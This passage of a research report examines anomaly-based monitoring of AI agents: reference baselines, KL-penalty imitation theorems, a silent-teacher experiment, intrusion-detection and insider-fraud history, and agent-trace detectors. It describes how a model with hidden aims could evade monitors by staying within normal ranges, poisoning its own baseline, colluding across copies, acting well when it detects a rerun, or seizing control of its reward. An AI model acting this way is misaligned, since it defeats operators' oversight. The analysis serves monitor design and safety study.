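The experiment used three policies for each of four grid games. A safe policy was trained in a version of the game where cheating was impossible, a cheating policy on the flawed score, and a good policy on the true goal. The test was whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the good policy above the other two.

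Suppose the safe policy earns 10 points on the flawed score, the good one 12 and the cheating one 20. The good policy's distance from the safe one is 2, and the cheating policy's is 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of distance is less than (12 − 10)/2 = 1. It beats the cheating one only if the penalty is more than (20 − 12)/(4 − 2) = 4, so no penalty lets it beat both.

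Opryshko and colleagues tested two measures of distance and two ways of adding randomness to the policies in each of the four games, which made 16 combinations. They did ten training runs for each combination. In nine combinations, no penalty strength worked for any of the ten runs, and only two combinations had a penalty strength that worked for all ten.

This is weaker evidence than a failed training run would be, because Opryshko and colleagues, who propose a rival method, compared finished policies and did not train any agent with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that was better than the safe one and still close to it. The choice of trusted policy probably also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues had their best result in the tomato game, where their trusted policy was a good policy with some random moves added, so better behaviour was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues'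 safe policies came from a different version of each game and transferred imperfectly.

The result doesn't apply directly to a monitor, because a monitor doesn't weigh distance against reward. But a similar problem arises whenever a useful new method is as far from normal as a harmful one. A threshold low enough to flag the harmful method will also flag the useful one, and an operator who wants agents to get better at their work will have to investigate both.

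### Whether the harm shows in time

Monitoring outcomes makes it harder for a model to appear normal, because it must keep both its actions and their effects within the usual range. Small errors in its imitation may also lead it into unusual situations. Harm that builds up gradually in something the operator measures is therefore the hardest kind to hide. An underdosed patient's glucose, for example, rises over many readings, so a doctor who receives an alarm would probably have time to correct the dose.

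In the example with two states, the agent crosses into the bad state in a single step and can't come back. A monitor that watches the state will detect the crossing only after it has happened. Some harm also goes unmeasured for a long time. If a coding agent leaves a security flaw in a website's code, the tests may pass and the site may run normally until somebody exploits the flaw months later. Until then, a record of test results and website traffic would have the same occupancy measure as an honest agent's. To catch the flaw earlier, a content monitor would have to examine the code.

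## Where a monitor's picture of normal behaviour comes from

Every test described so far compares an agent's behaviour with a reference distribution. The operator can get that distribution from four main sources, each of which requires trusting something different.

| Source of the reference | What the operator trusts | If the model had hidden aims from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Records of people doing the same work | That these people behaved acceptably and that an agent should work as they do | The reference stays clean |
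| A weaker model | That the weaker model has no hidden aims | The reference stays clean, unless the weaker model learned from the monitored one |
| The model's own past | That the model behaved well while the operator was recording it | The reference includes whatever the model was already doing |
| A designer's specification | That the designer foresaw what the job needs and what could go wrong | The reference stays clean |

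### What each source can and can't show

Records of human work don't depend on the monitored model, but agents work differently from people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four agent systems on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. Human and agent workflows matched 83% of the time in their broad steps, such as cleaning data and then making slides, and nearly always followed the same order. At the next level of detail, agents matched people who used code only 34.9% of the time, and people who didn't 7.1% of the time. The agents wrote code for almost everything, including design.

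A monitor that compared detailed steps would therefore flag agents constantly, while one that compared broad steps could miss a lot. In one task, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills entered plausible made-up figures in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases their summaries of an agent's steps often just repeated the user's instruction, so the made-up figures would look like ordinary data entry. Records of human work also increasingly include the use of AI. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, and people who left whole tasks to AI worked quite differently from people who used none.

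A weaker model may work more like the monitored model. An operator might trust an older or smaller model because it seems too limited to pursue a hidden plan. The guide model that Emde and colleagues used to keep chatbots on topic has a similar role. But the operator presumably uses the monitored model because it can do things the weaker one can't, and the monitor may flag it for doing them.

The agent's own past is the easiest record to collect. Microsoft's security service for AI agents builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as trying to use resources the agent doesn't usually use or signing in more often than usual. Microsoft describes these as possible signs that an attacker is exploiting the agent. The agent's past is a sensible reference for that threat because the record began before the attacker arrived.

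A baseline built from a model's own past behaviour is a poor reference if the model had hidden aims from its first day. If a bookkeeping agent has always sent 1% of payments to the wrong account, those payments are part of its baseline, so the monitor treats them as normal and is more likely to raise an alarm if they stop than if they continue.

A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), Microsoft's service now has a Learning Mode, which suppresses behavioural alerts for agents with too little history, both when they are new and after a period of inactivity. This prevents false alarms like the one raised when the healthcare worker logs in after six months away. A separate detection looks for malicious behaviour in new agents, and the operator has to rely on it until the baseline is ready.

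A specification doesn't need a record of past behaviour, but it usually lists what an agent may do without saying how often the agent normally does each thing. In a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), an agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% of its first 50 steps to 26% of its last 50 without breaking a rule. The agent could not have broken one, because the list of forbidden tools contained none that it could choose. A second monitor did detect the change, but it compared the agent with a fixed reference built from the agent's own first 50 steps, so it relied on a record of past behaviour.

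### What an imitator can't rule out

A record of human work lists only what people did. To give a probability to anything else, the operator needs an imitator, a model that learns from the record to predict what those people would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an imitator can differ from the people it imitates in a way that matters for safety.

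The paper studies a penalty that developers commonly use when training chatbots by reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title). The penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far, in KL divergence, from a base model that imitates human text. The hope is that a chatbot close to the base model will also be close to the people who wrote the text.

Suppose a clerk never deletes the backups. An imitator that has observed 1,000 of the clerk's sessions can't rule out deletion, because a clerk who deletes the backups once in 5,000 sessions would probably have left the same record. So the imitator gives deletion a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. This hardly counts as an error, since the divergence of the clerk from the imitator is −log₁₀ 0.999, or about 0.0004.

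Suppose an agent deletes the backups in one session out of 1,000. The agent matches the imitator exactly, so its divergence from the imitator is 0. But its divergence from the clerk includes the term 0.001 × log(0.001/0), which is infinite.

KL divergence can behave this way because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so if two villages are each within a mile of a church, they are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence is different with a choice between two actions, one of which the demonstrator never takes. The imitator and the agent both take that action with probability ε/2, for any small ε. The demonstrator and the agent are then each within ε of the imitator, but the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

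The infinite divergence means that a single deletion would prove the clerk wasn't at work, even though this agent deletes the backups only once in 1,000 sessions. The more worrying result is that an agent can make such an act certain with only a modest divergence.

### A theorem about new situations

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. A program of n bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and the imitator updates the weights as data arrive.

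According to Theorem 1, for any goal and any event happening for the first time, there is a policy that does almost as well as possible at the goal from then on while keeping its total divergence from the imitator below a bound, measured in bits. The bound is the sum of the lengths of code needed to describe the goal, the event, and a number that sets the target score given the history so far, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator was or how long the agent runs.

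The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts the high-scoring policy.
2. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum of the four lengths. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
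4. When the event happens, the twins still hold at least that share of the weight. The imitator therefore gives any future course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it, which keeps the divergence to at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, for example, the imitator would assign the twins a probability of at least about one in a million. Over 10,000 steps, 20 bits is an average of 0.002 bits per step. Most of those bits come at the switch, because once the new behaviour has begun, the imitator updates its estimate of the demonstrator and assigns a higher probability to more of the same behaviour.

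This matters if the highest-scoring policies are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent's highest-scoring policies often would be, because the agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it.

The theorem is a smaller problem for a monitor than for a training penalty. Twenty bits is a score of 6 on the base-10 scale from the card example, where the bank's threshold was 2. A monitor that examined the moment of the switch might therefore notice it, but one that averaged over the whole trajectory probably wouldn't. But the switch comes in a new situation, where the imitator's predictions of what an innocent agent would do are uncertain, so innocent behaviour may score highly too.

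The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that whatever happens for the first time takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to the reader last month with the simplest new thing in the reader's second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

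Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would make the problem worse. Only the highest-scoring actions would become more likely, even if the imitator were perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

### The silent teacher

Solomonoff induction can't run on a real computer, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an agent built on Mixtral wrote a teacher's. A program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

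The agent had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (natural-logarithm units, equal to 4.3 and 8.7 in base-10 units). With 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used much of this allowance at the start, after which silence added almost no divergence because Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour, with moderate success.

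Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

The argument that the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral is indirect. Making an act certain when the imitator gives it a probability of p moves the agent log(1/p) nats from the imitator, so 10 nats are enough for behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". That seems reasonable, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

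The experiment also supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that is rare in people. The theorem also requires that the best policies for a capable agent are simple, which the experiment doesn't show. The agent had no hidden aim, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

### An imitator that asks for help

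Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

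Suppose three plausible models of a clerk put the chance of approving a refund at 90%, 80% and 70%, and the chance of refusing it at 10%, 20% and 30%. The imitator then has a 70% chance of approving, a 10% chance of refusing and a 20% chance of asking for help. If even one plausible model gives an act zero probability, the imitator never takes that act on its own.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The cautious imitator avoids anything the demonstrator might never do, whereas an ordinary imitator can still give probability to actions the demonstrator hasn't clearly ruled out.

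Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that their imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, though they may never stop. They tested it by having it imitate an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible travel agents. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left.

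The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be among the models under consideration, which may be unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. The designer must also choose how unlikely a model must be before the imitator excludes it, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general advice on this. Nobody yet knows how to run the method at the scale of a modern language model. A small group of models could replace the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

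A monitor could use the same rule and send an action to a person for review if any plausible model of normal behaviour makes it very unlikely. This would cause more false alarms in new situations, where those models disagree most. It also wouldn't help if the reference came from the monitored model's own past, because the model under suspicion would then be supplying the examples of normal behaviour.

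### Updating the reference

Normal behaviour changes over time. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that new patches, devices and protocols can shift it on computer networks. A detector that keeps its old reference for normal behaviour then produces many false alarms and misses real attacks. Operators therefore update the reference, but the new one may include the change they wanted to detect.

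*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of an agent's own metrics, such as how often it chooses each tool or passes a case to a person. It says the operator should then keep updating this baseline, using weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But it also wants the monitor to catch gradual changes, such as a slow rise in the share of cases passed to people.

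These aims conflict when the change is slow enough. Suppose 1% of the online shop's refunds have no receipt, and the share grows by a twentieth each week, reaching nearly 13% after a year. At 2,100 refunds a week, a monitor that compares each week with the one before would find a rise from 21 such refunds to 22, which is well within chance variation. A monitor that compares each week with the first month would probably detect the growth within about ten weeks, but it would also keep raising alarms if the cause were innocent, such as a switch to paperless receipts.

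Disease surveillance has a similar problem, because the early cases of an outbreak can raise the baseline for later ones. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a standard algorithm that compares today's cases with the average of the previous seven days. A second version leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the day being tested, which helps detect a sudden outbreak but does little to detect a rise that takes months.

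Another approach is to check new data before adding them to the reference. Han and colleagues note that an anomaly detector can't distinguish a harmless shift from a real attack without human labels. Their system picks out the few new examples that best explain the shift, and an analyst labels them. This saves work, but the analyst may still approve harmful behaviour if it looks ordinary in the log.

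Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) go further in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* by letting software assign the labels. Their system adapted better than Han and colleagues' did on records of network traffic. If a model deliberately behaves normally, though, the software could label a harmful act as normal. The next version of the detector would then learn from that label, which could make the mistake permanent.

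An operator can also widen the monitor's picture of normal behaviour one alarm at a time. In Microsoft's service, an administrator who investigates an alarm can choose "Confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" also closes the case, but the system may continue to flag similar activity. Choosing "Confirm safe" reduces false alarms, but if the administrator is wrong, the system may also fail to flag similar activity later.

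An operator can keep a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one. The rolling baseline picks up sudden changes without many false alarms, and the fixed one shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed since the start. Comparing anomalies with the dates of software and model updates, as AWS advises, can help explain some of that change, and a person can investigate the rest. Neither baseline would reveal a habit that the agent already had in its first weeks.

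## What intrusion detection and human insiders show

For about forty years, computer security teams have compared behaviour with a record of normal use, mostly to catch people. Employers, auditors and sports authorities face a similar problem with insiders who look trustworthy.

### Profiles of normal use

In a 1980 technical report, the security consultant James Anderson suggested recognising intruders by how they departed from a user's usual habits. He expected authorised users who misused their access to be harder to catch, because their records might show nothing abnormal.

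Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design in 1987. Her system reads a computer's activity log and keeps a statistical profile of each user, including how often they log in and how much processor time their programs use. It raises an alarm when a new value lies more than d standard deviations from that user's average. For any distribution, at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, so with d = 4 a single measure gives false alarms at most 6.25% of the time. The design depends on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally.

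The main alternative was misuse detection, which searches the log for the patterns of known attacks and so can't detect one that nobody has described yet. Denning's profiles needed no description of the attack, so they could in principle catch new ones, as well as thieves who logged in with a stolen password and did only what its owner was allowed to do.

In the early 2000s, researchers showed that intruders could evade detectors trained on normal activity by imitating that activity closely enough. Early tests of such detectors had been encouraging. In the late 1990s, a neural network that learned the habits of ten users detected 96% of anomalous behaviour, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, but the anomalies were random usage patterns, and a real intruder has no reason to act at random.

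By 2010, researchers had studied anomaly detection extensively, but operators of real networks still relied mainly on lists of known attacks. To explain this, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than things unlike any of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only.

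Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that every false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, whereas a bookshop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book. Real attacks are rare enough that false alarms easily outnumber them. Network traffic also varies so much from hour to hour that harmless oddities are common. An alarm shows that some traffic is unusual, but the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack. Researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing how serious these problems were. They recommended that designers pick one specific threat, keep the detector's task narrow and learn why it works when it does.

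They also considered deliberate evasion, but advised researchers to deal with the other difficulties first because those did more damage in practice. Much of the disappointing record therefore involves attackers who made no special effort to look normal, and a model that deliberately behaved normally would be harder to detect than most of them.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed an AI security engineer about years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically. The engineer said "We never really succeeded at that" and that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better.

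### Making the intruder settle for less

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) models detection as a game in which the defender considers what the intruder wants, which an ordinary anomaly detector ignores. The defender first sets the probability of inspecting each kind of event, and can inspect no more than a fixed share of innocent events. The intruder then studies these probabilities and picks the most profitable action, but gets nothing if the defender inspects it.

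Let R be what an action is worth to the intruder and c the chance that the defender inspects it. The intruder's expected gain is (1 − c)R. To keep this at or below some value V for every possible action, the defender needs

c ≥ 1 − V/R

so actions worth no more than V need no inspection, and more valuable ones need more.

Suppose a dishonest clerk at the online shop can take £50, £100 or £500 with a single false refund. To limit the clerk's expected gain to £50, the shop must inspect half of all £100 refunds and 90% of all £500 refunds. If 94% of innocent refunds are for £50, 5% for £100 and 1% for £500, the shop will inspect 3.4% of innocent refunds. If it can inspect only 2% of them, the lowest limit it can set on the clerk's expected gain rises to about £77.

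The formula works when the defender can see exactly what the intruder did. On a computer network, the defender often sees only the total of the intruder's traffic and an innocent user's. Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network for this case in rounds. In each round, a simulated intruder searched for the action that would gain it the most against the current neural network. Training then adjusted the neural network to reduce the gain from that action while keeping to the false-alarm limit.

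They compared the result with four standard anomaly detectors on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system, the internet's address book. The scenario was an intruder trying to move data out of a network, with false alarms limited to 5%. The gains below are a proxy for the amount of data taken, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Detector | Intruder's best expected gain | Gain from that action if not flagged | Chance that it is flagged |
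|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against an intruder | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
| Cluster-based detector | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

The intruder could expect to take 46% more against the best standard detector than against the network trained with an intruder in mind, which Petrova and colleagues round to 50%. The trained network did better than the isolation forest because it made large thefts unprofitable, not because it caught the intruder more often. Both detectors flag the intruder's best action about 60% of the time, but the intruder has a third less to gain against the trained network.

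An intruder who cared more about staying hidden could take less to reduce the risk of being caught. In the refund example, a clerk who never takes more than £50 at a time will never be inspected. The monitor then limits the rate of harm but doesn't expose the person responsible, as with the card thief who kept to small supermarket payments.

The cap applies to each occasion, which in the experiment was a 20-second interval, so the total harm can still grow for as long as the intruder remains. The defender also has to know what the intruder values. If the clerk wanted customers' addresses more than money, inspecting the largest refunds would give little protection. A false-alarm limit of 5% is also too high for a busy network, where an analyst could not investigate one in twenty innocent events.

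### A backdoor after 29 months

Some people have behaved normally for years before anyone discovered what they were doing. XZ Utils is a free data-compression package included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, the programmer Russ Cox dates the start of the attack to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. Jia Tan did useful work, gained the maintainer's trust and eventually helped to run the project. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor, hidden code that appeared to give an outsider access to other people's computers.

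Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins on his test systems were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8 with the new release installed. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also reporting errors. Freund, who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, first suspected a problem with one Linux distribution's copy of the package, then traced it to XZ itself. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 29 months after the first contribution. Most distributions had not yet adopted the affected releases, except in pre-release versions.

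An anomaly in how long logins took exposed the backdoor. A monitor that compared Jia Tan's conduct with that of other volunteers would have missed it. This counts against the fourth premise of the argument, that nothing else anyone observes gives the culprit away. To look normal in every record, Jia Tan would have had to foresee everything the software's users might measure.

Freund's discovery also involved luck. He noticed the half-second delay because he was measuring performance, and most people would have ignored it. This one success can't show how often a side effect will expose a backdoor in time, because nobody knows how many backdoors have caused no delay.

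### How employers discover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about cases of employee fraud they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Half the frauds had lasted at least 12 months before anyone detected them. A third were detected within six months, and their median loss was $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million.

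Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers. Automated transaction monitoring detected only 50 of the 1,044 cases in ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method.

The frauds that automated monitoring found had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 24 for those the employer learned about from the police. Monitoring may work faster, or it may find the kinds of fraud that are easy to find early. These figures leave out undiscovered frauds, so the typical fraud may last longer than 12 months.

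In the figures, the frauds that last longest don't do the least damage per month, although we would expect them to if monitoring mainly forced fraudsters to steal slowly.

| Type of fraud | Median months before detection | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| False financial statements | 24 | $41,700 |
| Expense claims | 18 | $1,900 |
| Billing | 14 | $6,400 |
| Payroll | 13 | $4,800 |
| Theft of cash on hand | 9 | $2,200 |

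Expense fraud does fit, since it is slow and takes a long time to find. But financial statement fraud lasts even longer and does by far the most damage each month, possibly because the people who prepare the accounts also control much of the record that others would check them against. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer than those by ordinary employees, with a median of 23 months compared with eight, and cost $475,000 compared with $50,000. An executive can approve large or unusual payments as part of the job, so less of the fraud would look abnormal. The same concern applies to AI agents with broad permissions.

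Investigators reported in hindsight that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. ACFE has no matching figure for honest employees, so the 84% isn't a detection rate. If half of honest employees also show such signs, the signs would do little to identify the dishonest ones.

### Comparing athletes with their own past

Sports authorities run one of the most carefully designed typicality monitors for people, the athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced for blood in 2009. It checks for the effects of doping on the athlete's body, whereas a conventional drug test is a content monitor because it checks for a banned substance.

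Levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, vary so much among healthy people that one high result is weak evidence of doping. The athlete biological passport therefore starts with a range based on athletes in general and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it as results from the same athlete accumulate. The software flags a value outside the range that should contain 99% of that athlete's results without doping.

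One of the measures it tracks is the OFF-score,

OFF = haemoglobin − 60 × √(reticulocytes)

with haemoglobin in grams per litre and reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells, as a percentage of all red cells. When an athlete has extra red cells, the body makes fewer new ones, so haemoglobin is high while reticulocytes are low. An athlete with values of 150 and 1% scores 90. If the values change to 165 and 0.5%, the score rises to about 123. Neither change need be remarkable by itself, but the combination is much more suspicious. Designers could choose this description because they knew how blood doping affects the body.

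At a 99% range, the software will flag about one in a hundred results from athletes who haven't doped, so no athlete is found guilty on a flag alone. Experts examine the profile without knowing the athlete's name and consider other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude. A case can go ahead only if three of them agree that doping is the likely cause.

The passport doesn't catch everyone. In a trial that Ashenden and colleagues published in 2011, ten volunteers took a banned drug that stimulates red-cell production for up to 12 weeks. Their haemoglobin mass rose by about 10% on average, but the passport software flagged none of them. The trial was small, and it tested the software without the experts. Still, the result is consistent with the study of network intruders. A personal range makes extreme doping riskier and limits how much an athlete can gain by doping within it,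 but the smaller gain may still be enough to win a race.

Starting from a general population also helps in an agent's first weeks. An athlete who is already doping at the first test has no clean record of their own, but extreme values would still stand out against those of other athletes. Similarly, an operator could start with a baseline from people or trusted models and adjust it only gradually to the AI agent's own record.

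### The ADAMS programme

From 2011 to 2014, the American military research agency DARPA ran a $35 million programme, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), that tried to find dangerous insiders by looking for anomalies in very large datasets. Its targets included soldiers in good mental health who became homicidal or suicidal, and government employees who abused their access to share secrets. DARPA had in mind the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan, who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and the intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning, who gave classified documents to WikiLeaks. Counterintelligence staff were to receive the results.

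A soldier whose state of mind deteriorates may start to behave differently, so comparing the soldier's behaviour with their own past might help a monitor. But a spy who joined an agency to steal its secrets has no innocent past to compare with.

The University of Maryland's 2015 final report on its ADAMS research described a system for identifying malicious users of a network. In tests on data from public websites such as Wikipedia and Slashdot, the system could pick out vandals and other malicious users. Another ADAMS team searched a real company's computer records for invented insiders, whose activity a separate group had inserted. Both tests provide evidence about detection in large datasets, but they don't measure how often a system would catch a careful spy. Vandals usually want people to see what they have done, and an invented insider is only as careful as its inventors make it. Real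 cases can't replace these tests because there are too few of them and most are too secret to use.

### What practitioners expect of AI

Bollinger and colleagues asked how much of this experience applies to AI systems that escape human control. They held 14 interviews with practitioners in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source intelligence and AI safety. Three interviews covered how a rogue AI system might behave differently from a person.

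One of the three, an AI safety researcher, considered anomaly detection the best available way to find threats that nobody has seen before. A list of known attacks doesn't help there, because there is no confirmed case of an AI system carrying out an attack entirely on its own account. But the same researcher expected that a sufficiently advanced AI could make its behaviour indistinguishable from legitimate activity. These opinions are compatible, because anomaly detection may be the best method for unknown threats in general and still fail against the most capable ones.

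The three experts put little trust in the timing of a system's actions as a sign of trouble. They had more confidence in what a system produces. The two warning signs they named were doing far more than a task requires and applying great skill to a trivial goal. Both might reveal a careless AI system, but a model trying to look normal would presumably avoid them.

One of the experts thought the first rogue AI systems might be less rational than in the usual threat models, and might act strangely or replay patterns from their training data. If so, typicality monitoring could be useful early on and less so as models improve. This is informed speculation, based on only three people's judgement and no real cases.

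Other interviewees worried more about the people doing the monitoring. As agents prove useful, their users check the results less carefully and lose track of what the agents have done. A long run of normal behaviour could therefore weaken the other safeguards even if the model did not plan it.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The practitioners disagreed about how far to treat an AI system like a human adversary. A software engineer recommended using the same security measures for agents as for people, because the two increasingly work through the same accounts and tools. An open-source investigator found the comparison "more restrictive than helpful", because even an unfamiliar group of human attackers has to contend with money, laws and politics, which help an analyst guess what it will do. Bollinger and colleagues reply that an agent working inside an organisation also has plenty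 of context, including its assigned task, its permissions and the people it serves. A model that deliberately behaves normally is usually in this position, so it resembles a human insider more than an unknown attacker.

The median fraud by a human insider lasts a year, which gives colleagues and auditors many chances to notice it. An AI agent might do as much damage in an afternoon, long before anyone could report it. But a fast agent also produces evidence quickly, which helps the defender unless a few acts are enough to do the damage.

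A larger difference is that a model can be copied. A dishonest clerk usually works among honest ones, and more than half of the tips about fraud come from other employees. If an organisation replaces its clerks with a hundred copies of one model, all of them may share the same hidden aim. Comparing the copies with each other would then not reveal it, and the operator couldn't count on one copy to report another. Collusion between people is a milder form of this problem. Frauds by three or more people cost a median of $324,000, almost six times as much as frauds by one person, although both lasted a median of 12 months. Customers and human staff could still complain about what the copies did.

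However, evidence against one copy of a model counts against all the copies, whereas an employer who catches one dishonest clerk has much less reason to suspect the others.

Operators can also keep far better records of a model than of a person. Much of what a clerk thinks, says and does goes unrecorded, but an operator who controls the computers can save everything an agent reads and writes, along with every tool it uses. Few organisations have such complete records. Bollinger and colleagues note that cloud providers hold many of the most useful logs, and that agents on private machines may leave none that an outsider can see. Even complete records of a model would lack the usual human motives and slips that can expose a person, such as a fraudster spending the money on a new car that neighbours notice.

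The greatest advantage over human cases is that an operator can inspect a model and run it again. Nobody could examine Jia Tan's thoughts or repeat October 2021 with a different maintainer. With a saved copy of a model, an operator can restore the same situation, change one detail and compare the results, as often as the budget allows. If the model would do something harmful in one run out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent reruns have a 95% chance of producing that behaviour at least once.

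That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the reruns as it did at work. A rerun may lack something that the original situation had, such as a live connection to a bank, and a model that notices this might behave well throughout the test. People who know that an auditor is watching do the same, but an auditor can't put a person through the same situation 3,000 times and erase their memory after each one.

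## Anomaly detectors built for AI agents

Even with a complete log of an agent's work, an operator needs a program that detects unusual behaviour in the log and raises an alarm. Three research systems, TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, do this in different ways.

### Learning the usual order of tool calls

The detector in *TraceAegis* learns from records of which tools an agent called, in what order, what inputs it gave them, and what they returned. One test agent, which works in a clinic, looks up a list of symptoms, calls a tool that recommends departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. The detector learns what normal behaviour looks like in three steps.

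1. It works out from past traces which tools come before others and which can come in any order.
2. It splits each trace into short units. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological distress, one unit ends in orthopaedics and another in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

The detector flags a new trace if it contains a unit that has never occurred before. Otherwise, a language model compares the details with the rules. This second check raises an alarm when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department, even though other patients go there every day.

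The result is yes or no, with no threshold to adjust. The first check tests only whether a unit has ever occurred, so it can't detect an agent that uses familiar units at unusual frequencies. Later data can add to the learned order of tools but can't remove anything from it, so misbehaviour in the original records may stay in the profile.

The developers tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchasing for a car manufacturer, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces came from improper tasks, such as searching for sensitive files, or from malicious instructions in a tool's reply. The other half followed a familiar order but contained a wrong match, such as pairing back pain with psychiatry. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, the detector caught 96% of the abnormal traces in the clinic and 93% in purchasing. Its precision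 (the share of alarms that are real) implies false-alarm rates of about 3% and 7%.

In purchasing, the detector caught all 150 traces from improper tasks and malicious replies but missed 20 of the 150 wrong matches. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, it missed 86 wrong matches. The second check therefore depends heavily on the language model's judgement, as a content monitor does. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team produced.

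### How the description of a trajectory affects the score

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, compared several ways of representing an agent's plan. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

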